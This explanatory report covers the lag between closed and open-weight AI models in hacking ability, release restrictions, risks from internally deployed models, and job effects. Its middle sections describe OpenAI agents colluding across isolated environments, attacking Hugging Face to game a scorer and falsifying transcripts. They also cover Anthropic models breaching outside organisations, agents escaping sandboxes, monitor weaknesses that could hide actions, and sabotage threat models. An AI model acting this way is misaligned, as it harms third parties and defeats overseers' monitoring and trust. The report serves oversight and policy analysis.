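The third route is distillation from a rival's model. Axios reported that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of accounts to distil Claude through millions of exchanges. Few criminals could train a competitive model this way, so distillation matters mainly because it could help a developer of open-weight models catch up sooner. Distillation is much harder if only a few approved organisations can query the original model.

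Stealing the weights is potentially the fastest route, because a thief doesn't have to wait for a release or for a rival to catch up. The thief would still need suitable chips and the skill to run the model. A state is most likely to have both, and might keep the model to itself. But if thieves published the weights, anyone could download the model immediately.

Better software around public models might also reproduce part of a restricted capability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that Japan's Sakana AI claims to reach the level of Mythos by switching between publicly available models, and that the security firm Aisle claims to beat Mythos in several tests. Both companies are promoting their own products.

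The fastest of these routes determines when a malicious user gets a capability. Only open weights leave a public record good enough to measure.

### The open-weight lag

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. That day's lag was the time between the two dates.

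To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If an open-weight model beat an earlier leader in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months, and the average capability gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11.

These two averages seem to disagree. The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so 8 points should represent about six months:

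8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's lenient test for catching up. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the earlier leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the estimated lag depends on the rule used. It came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead in November 2025. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was therefore about five months behind. Under the generous rule, it would be closer to the frontier if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in just 5% of the samples. A reasonable estimate is therefore that an open-weight model might match today's best public model in four months and probably will in six.

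Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which are harder to tune for, so the true lag may be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though outside hosting companies may degrade the open-weight models, which would exaggerate the difference. In May CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

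Epoch also counts only models with enough public scores, which leaves out most of the models companies keep private. If a company keeps a model private for about two months, an open-weight equivalent should arrive six to eight months after the company's staff first had the capability.

### The lag in hacking ability

The lag in the subject that matters for a particular kind of misuse can be shorter or longer than the average across many subjects, so AISI measured hacking separately, in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks that each test one skill, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

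The second test used "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. Together, the results give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

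AISI warns against applying these figures to anything except hacking. It also says the figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Its testers made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, which might partly make up for the DeepSeek model's lower ability.

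### How quickly hacking ability is rising

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

The clearest sign came from The Last Ones, a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI report that by July four publicly released closed models had completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, and its designers deliberately left a route through it, so success shows that a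 model can attack a small, badly protected organisation once it has a foothold.

AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, which has much stronger protection and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the series of tests to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

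The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI intended. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. The NCSC considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own.

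OpenAI's own risk levels also changed quickly. On 5 February 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, which broadly means that a model removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. About seven months later, on 1 September, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", which means roughly that a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from little more than a stated goal. The first label was a precaution, so the ability itself may have taken longer than seven months to develop. But Zero Energy supports the second label, because AISI gave the models only an objective and they worked out the rest.

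### Have open-weight models matched April's result?

If the lag in hacking is four to seven months, open-weight models should have matched Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. The table applies the same range to Zero Energy, starting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

| Capability | First closed model | Expected in open weights | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
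| Complete The Last Ones | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts in July |
| Build working exploits as often as Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | GLM-5.3, released in August, came close on one benchmark |
| Solve Zero Energy | September 2026 | January–April 2027 | The NCSC expects comparable models during 2027 |

Kimi K3 succeeded slightly earlier than expected, but it did not fully match Mythos Preview. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 22 for Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best American models of July. One success in ten may still be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, as long as failed attempts don't alert anyone.

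The evidence is mixed on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that could easily be chance. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's own hacking index. Counting back from late August, that matches the frontier's level in January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

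GLM-5.3's success at finding software flaws may come partly from memory. The security company Irregular reviewed the model's successful attempts to find flaws planted in open-source code and found that memorised code played a part in about 80% of them. In separate tests of complete attacks, the model finished three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model (Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026)).

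In November, the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on websites it had built for the purpose, so the models could not have memorized the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test included no Claude model. The lag may therefore matter little for routine flaws, which several models now find reliably.

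By the end of August, open-weight models had probably matched Mythos Preview at some kinds of hacking, but not yet at long attacks. A lag of four to seven months has been a reasonable guide so far. The NCSC uses a similar range, four to six months, to forecast that open-weight models will match Astra at hacking during 2027.

### What defenders can do with the time

Restricted access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a little under five months to fix weaknesses before attackers could get a similar model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai was due to publish the weights of its similar model, GLM-5.3, in late August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for security tests.

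Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software in that time, according to Fasano and colleagues. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April alone, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla credits both more capable models and its own better methods for using them.

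A fix protects people only once they install it. Suppose defenders need one month to find a flaw, two to write and test the fix, and three to get it onto most computers. That takes six months, so a five-month head start would leave many users exposed even though the fix was ready after three.

Fixes can also help attackers, because open-source projects often publish the corrected code before they send users an update, and the correction can reveal the flaw. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

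Firefox should have been one of the best-prepared products, since its developers had used Mythos Preview for months. Despite Epoch's result, that work still helps, because attackers can no longer use the old flaws against anyone who has updated. But developers keep finding new flaws, and attackers can try to exploit each one before users install the published fix. A head start of a few months can give developers time to clear a backlog, but lasting protection requires users to install fixes much sooner after they are published. The NCSC now tells organisations to install them within hours rather than days.

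Large organisations may struggle to move that fast. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would favour attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A mistake by a defender's AI could shut down the systems it was meant to protect, and an attacker has much less to lose.

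So far there is little evidence of a wave of AI attacks. Martin reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to 31 August, but that period ended just as GLM-5.3 became available to download. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and stolen accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. AI can make such attacks cheaper and more frequent without any new ability, so an increase could begin well before open-weight models match the best closed ones.

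In late November an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept millions of benefit claimants out of many online services for at least five days. TRT Haber called it AI-assisted but did not identify the model, and the government had not named a culprit. The timing, about three months after GLM-5.3's expected release, fits the idea that downloadable models are now causing serious harm, but the attacker could also have used an older model or got around the safeguards of a commercial one.

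### Why biology may be different

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model that answers every question correctly may still not help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work on laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The main measure was whether participants completed a core set of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did. The difference was not statistically significant.

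Those percentages correspond to about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices, but not a moderate one. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and pooling the results gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both worse performance with AI and a large benefit.

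Newer models could give more help with laboratory work, and people can now download models that are stronger overall than some of the best of mid-2025. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, compared with 147 for OpenAI's o3. General ability is a poor guide to how much a model can help in the laboratory. Downloadable models may also have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

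Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Such trials take months, so their results usually describe models that developers have already replaced. The four-to-seven-month lag in hacking can't substitute for such a trial, because it estimates when a capability spreads, and it is still unclear whether any model gives novices a dangerous capability in biology.

### The dispute over restricting release

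Restricting a model gives the companies that hold it a lot of power over who can defend themselves. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made this case when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed-model companies. Small teams maintain software that large companies depend on, but they are less likely to be approved as partners.

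Restriction also serves the companies' commercial interests, because it limits distillation by rivals and keeps customers dependent on one supplier. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic warned about, competes with Anthropic's own product. An open-source security researcher told Axios in June that restricting the best American models could leave defenders less able to anticipate what attackers would soon be able to do.

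There is at least one practical example in favour of openness. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's own agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware group can change its methods in a week but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly.

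The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same model. Firefox provides evidence for both. Restricted access to a model helped Mozilla fix hundreds of flaws, and an open-weight model later turned new fixes into attacks. Skilled developers can clearly benefit, but most organisations only install fixes that others write, and more access to AI won't make them do so sooner. This favours delaying the release of weights for models with the most dangerous abilities, because a developer can open up a restricted model later but can't recall weights once they are published.

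Concerns about entrenchment are a good reason to limit the length of the delay and give more organisations access. Z.ai gave a few security partners an early look at GLM-5.3, but two weeks was too short for most software makers to find flaws and distribute fixes. Once downloadable models have the same ability, though, an open-ended restriction no longer keeps that ability from attackers, but it still keeps smaller defenders from using the restricted model.

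## Risks that arise before a model is released

Delaying a model's release can give defenders time to prepare, but it does not protect against a model that its developer is already running. Staff may use a new model, often with fewer safeguards, to write code and train its successor for weeks or months before customers get access.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compared powerful AI with dangerous pathogens, which researchers must handle securely long before anyone develops a product from them. Most companies' safety policies concentrated instead on testing a model before release, which makes sense for products like cars and toys that mainly endanger their users.

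### How harm can begin inside a company

Training rewards an AI agent for results. If the agent can earn the reward through a shortcut, it may learn to look for shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. If the developer then gives it a hard task, a lot of computing power and access to other software, the agent may search for another method when the intended one fails, and a weakness in the surrounding systems can let it act where it has no permission. A more capable agent will find more of these weaknesses, and the damage can continue until someone notices.

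In the most serious version, agents keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission, which METR calls a "rogue deployment". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very resistant to countermeasures. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

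A model can sabotage its developer's research without escaping. If it picked up a harmful goal in training, or an attacker tampered with it, it could add a flaw to training code that staff asked it to write. Reviewers might miss the flaw because agents produce more code than people can read closely. The next model would then inherit the flaw and take on even more of the work. Charnock and colleagues add that such a model could manipulate safety research, so the tests that should expose the problem might give a reassuring result.

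Most of the evidence for sabotage is about what models could do. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In rare cases the model had sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, which is far less serious than deliberately corrupting its successor.

A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. Releasing a closed model adds little to this risk, because customers never receive the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the model's abilities without the developer's monitoring and filters. METR points out that a company can withdraw a product or stop its staff from using a model, but ending a training run doesn't prevent the theft of weights it has already produced. AI Frontiers warns that a security failure could also affect later models,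 because internal models help to build them.

A model could give a few people a decisive advantage if it did work that would otherwise take thousands of skilled staff. Its owners could run many copies at once on research, hacking or persuasion, then use the gains to build a better model. Rivals, courts and voters would struggle to respond to an advantage they didn't know about. Leaders who want to do something illegal normally need employees to cooperate, and employees can refuse or report them, so a model that complies with every request removes part of that check.

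Kwon and Casper note that one employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals, so the danger doesn't have to come from a company's leaders. Safeguards against insiders can also lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one such lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that Anthropic disclosed it in August.

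Of these four risks, a decisive advantage has the least evidence. A company with a two-month lead and several close rivals would find it hard to dominate anyone. The risk would become much more serious if one developer's lead grew to a year or more, or if progress became so fast that a two-month lead was decisive.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI gave its agents the hacking tasks in a benchmark called ExploitGym. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two models took part in the attack: an internal research prototype, which led it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and some had far more computing power for each task than customers can get.

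Some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that set out to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

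The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained each one. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the staff running the test. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

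OpenAI ran its own investigation and also invited two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee to investigate at the company for six days. As usual, METR took no payment, but the outside investigators used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They concluded that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that together the agents had done things none could have done alone. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the attack was "a major warning shot".

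The investigation mostly covered one week and excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts checked, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. These limits don't cast doubt on the break-in itself, which the victim discovered, but they make the agents' reasons for joining less certain.

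A shorter release lag would not have prevented the attack. Sol took part alongside the more advanced prototype, so the cause was not simply that OpenAI had a secret model far ahead of its products. Impossible tasks, missing safeguards, a lot of computing power and weak monitoring all contributed. Any developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities may create some of these conditions.

### Anthropic's breaches

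Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved. The models reached the open internet from test environments Anthropic believed it had sealed off, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A mistake like this can cause harm even if a model follows its instructions, because a model told to attack a simulated company may not realise that its target is real.

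METR was investigating these breaches in early October. Its list of publications (METR, 2026) includes no separate report on them up to 5 November, so the public account still comes mainly from Anthropic.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes another problem in the document containing the new estimate, an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. OpenAI's review after the July Hugging Face attack also covered earlier activity, and by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number doesn't show how many organisations were harmed,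 but it makes it hard to treat the July attack as an isolated event.

### Two ways to misjudge a hidden model

People who judge AI by the models they can use will tend to underestimate the risk inside companies. Suppose a company releases a model two months after finishing it, and researchers then take six months to test it and publish a study. By the time legislators read the study, the model is eight months old. At 15 ECI points a year, the company's best model would be 10 points ahead of the one in the study:

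15 × 8 / 12 = 10 points

The newer model could handle tasks about four times as long, by Naam's rule that the time horizon doubles with every five points. The study would understate the risk even more if the public model had strict safeguards and the internal one did not. More testing of public models would not fully solve this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about behaviour in other settings from a test. An internal agent with access to a company's code works in a very different setting from a chatbot.

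People can be easier to harm when they don't know what a model can do. METR gives the example of realistic fake images, which fool people more easily if they don't know a model can produce them and so aren't suspicious of what they see.

The opposite error is to believe whatever companies say about models nobody else can test. A company may exaggerate a hidden model's abilities to impress investors, or understate its risks to avoid regulation. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but the evidence came from Anthropic. The company's risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), but even a long report can't replace access to the model. The report also described the situation as of 15 July, a month before it was published.

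Some of this doubt is reasonable. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found in May that Anthropic's case was inadequate, though the claim it was meant to support could still be true.

The best evidence about unreleased models comes from events that people outside the company can observe. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, so nobody can dismiss the incident as marketing. The attack confirms that internal agents can do serious harm, but it doesn't confirm any company's claim about how many months its private models are ahead of public ones.

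### When a government is the user

Government agencies face many of the same risks. American evaluators test some company models with reduced safeguards or none, much as OpenAI was doing before the Hugging Face attack. Agencies that use AI to write important software could also face sabotage. NDTV reports that, for this reason, Anthropic's risk assessment covered governments as well as AI developers.

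Governments may have better protection against theft and escape. A classified network with no internet connection makes it harder for an agent to reach an outside company and for foreign spies to reach the agent. However, Senator Warner's account of the NSA's test of Mythos suggests that a classified network is not necessarily secure. Putting a copy of a model on a government network also gives thieves another place to steal it from.

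Public agencies answer to courts and legislatures in ways that private companies do not. But judges can review only the disputes brought to them, and the main case of 2026 began because Anthropic sued the Pentagon over its supply-chain designations. If a secret government AI agent damaged another secret system, people outside the government might never know. A lead in AI could also be more dangerous if a state held it, because a state already has police, soldiers and surveillance powers.

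The United States has no obvious body to investigate such an accident. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. It would need security clearances and legal independence to investigate intelligence agencies as well.

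### Whether the pauses held

A pause in training or internal use can stop agents from doing further harm while a company repairs its security. It doesn't reduce the risk that someone will steal an existing model, and it gives outsiders no information unless the company also explains what went wrong.

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

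OpenAI used the time to test whether teams of agents could break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may still exist.

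Outside researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. OpenAI appears to have kept its promise by its own standard, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that the standard was high enough.

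Anthropic has called for slower development across the industry but did not commit to a general pause of its own. METR's autumn assessment gives no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic, but it compared periods of a year or more, so it could easily have missed a change in September or October.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff. This could narrow the information gap much more than a test shortly before release would, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

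Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources saying that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wants to remove confidential information, not approve the full text.

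Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms in this role should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If Anthropic treats Accenture as a new evaluator, it could also have the right to approve Accenture's reports, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge.

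OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October. It also dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, embedded evaluators will learn less if staff are afraid to talk to them.

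METR's 11 weeks of work at Anthropic are the closest test so far of Amodei's pledge. Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence afterward, but the work began in August, before the pledge, so the redactions do not prove that he broke it. The available evidence suggests that the companies have given outsiders more access, as they promised, but have only partly kept their promise of independence.

METR can't do this work without the companies' permission, and it has been open about the pressure this creates. Any participant in its assessment of four companies could have withdrawn without an announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It needs their money less, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

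The companies also have good reason to limit access, because each outside organisation that holds confidential information gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems.

### What reporting duties add

Legal reporting duties could reduce this dependence on permission, but existing ones close little of the gap. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require are confidential, so they may inform a regulator without correcting the public's view. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Congress has had to rely on requests for information. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) describes a letter in which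 Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions about the attack.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how long internal agents run without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and who has access to the models. This information would help outsiders judge the risks of sabotage and insider misuse. But a detailed description of how developers monitor their agents could help an agent evade the monitoring, so the researchers suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

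A serious investigation would require more than reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need: the models, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to search training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI voluntarily provided part of this in July and August.

### How the release lag affects each risk

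A shorter lag reduces some of these risks and increases others. The table is based on a constant pace of progress, and it includes misuse by customers because that is the main reason to delay a release.

| Risk | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Agents acting outside instructions | Less time to find faults before many customers run the model | More time to find faults, but also more internal use with fewer safeguards |
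| Sabotage of research | Outside users may notice faults before the model has done much work on its successor | The model may shape more of its successor before outsiders can test it |
| Theft | A stolen model is ahead of public ones for less time, but the weights still need protection | A stolen model gives the thief a longer lead, so it is a more valuable target |
| Decisive advantage | Customers and rivals gain similar abilities sooner | The few people with access have longer to use their lead and extend it |
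| Misjudgement by outsiders | Public evidence is more recent | Public evidence is older, and people depend more on the company's claims |
| Misuse by customers | Defenders have less time to prepare | Defenders have more time, if they get early access |

The lag matters least for theft and for agents acting outside their instructions, because both can happen on the first day a model runs. Only better security and monitoring can address them that early. Misjudgement depends much more on the lag, but a company that hasn't released a model can still reduce misjudgement by publishing detailed test results early, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

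## When effects on jobs follow

Effects on jobs are likely to come later than misuse or accidents, partly because many employers don't use AI yet.

### From capability to hiring

For AI to take over work people now do, a model must be able to do the task, do it reliably, and cost less than a person. Employers must then adopt it and change how many people they hire. Each step can add months or years.

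Reliability and cost are hard to separate, because someone has to pay for the failures. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours at $60 an hour, or $480. An agent attempts it for $40 and a colleague on the same pay checks the result. If the agent has failed, the employee does the whole task. With a success rate of p, the expected cost in dollars is:

40 + 60 × hours of checking + 480 × (1 − p)

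| Agent's success rate | One hour of checking | Four hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $340 | $520 |
| 80% | $196 | $376 |
| 95% | $124 | $304 |

An agent that fails half the time saves money if its work is quick to check but loses money if checking takes four hours. Employers whose work is hard to check may therefore have to wait for a much better model. The example also assumes that the colleague catches every failure, but one missed error in a contract could wipe out the savings from many tasks.

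Adoption can take the longest. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if capability keeps rising fast, because products, users and institutions need time to catch up. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though its drawbacks are obvious. Access also doesn't guarantee use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. *Lab vs. Life* quotes the two researchers as expecting the economic transformation to take decades.

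People who expect faster effects think AI will remove some of these obstacles itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggested that, if the trend holds, systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks. Such a system might connect a company's old software to new tools or rewrite the company's procedures, which is much of the work of adoption. It could not change a licensing law or decide who is liable for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though they don't expect that alone to overcome obstacles outside the technology.

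*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects could start gradually and still lead to a different kind of transformation from those brought by earlier technologies. This is a good reason not to treat today's modest effects as a forecast, but it doesn't show when larger effects would begin.

### When agents could do a day's work

A useful milestone is 80% success on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, roughly a working day. METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so reaching eight hours takes:

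log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks is about 15 minutes. Eight hours is 32 times as long, or five doublings. The table starts from Mythos Preview's announcement in April 2026 and from OpenAI's October data.

| Kind of task | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | 1.4 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
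| OpenAI's real research tasks | 5 | June 2028 | September 2029 |

Some models already on sale may have reached the milestone on METR's tests. Naam's figure of about four hours for Mythos Preview would bring the dates in the first row forward by one to three months. The dates in the second row depend far more on the doubling time. If the doubling time is 19 months, as OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply, agents would not get there until 2034.

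The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 2030 for this milestone, later than every date in the table. If the panel was thinking of tasks like METR's, a date in mid-2030 implies a doubling time of about three years, far slower than anything METR has recorded. For tasks like OpenAI's, it implies about nine months, only a little slower than METR's average since 2019. Much of the disagreement over dates may therefore come from different ideas of what counts as an eight-hour task, rather than of how fast AI will improve.

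These dates don't show when employers would need fewer staff. At an 80% success rate, one task in five still fails, and the second row covers only work that AI researchers chose to delegate. But a tool that handles many ten-minute tasks cheaply could reduce the need for some junior staff long before agents can work for a day.

### Output and adoption so far

Software development is the best place to look for early effects, because coding agents are strong and companies keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, and merging it means accepting it.

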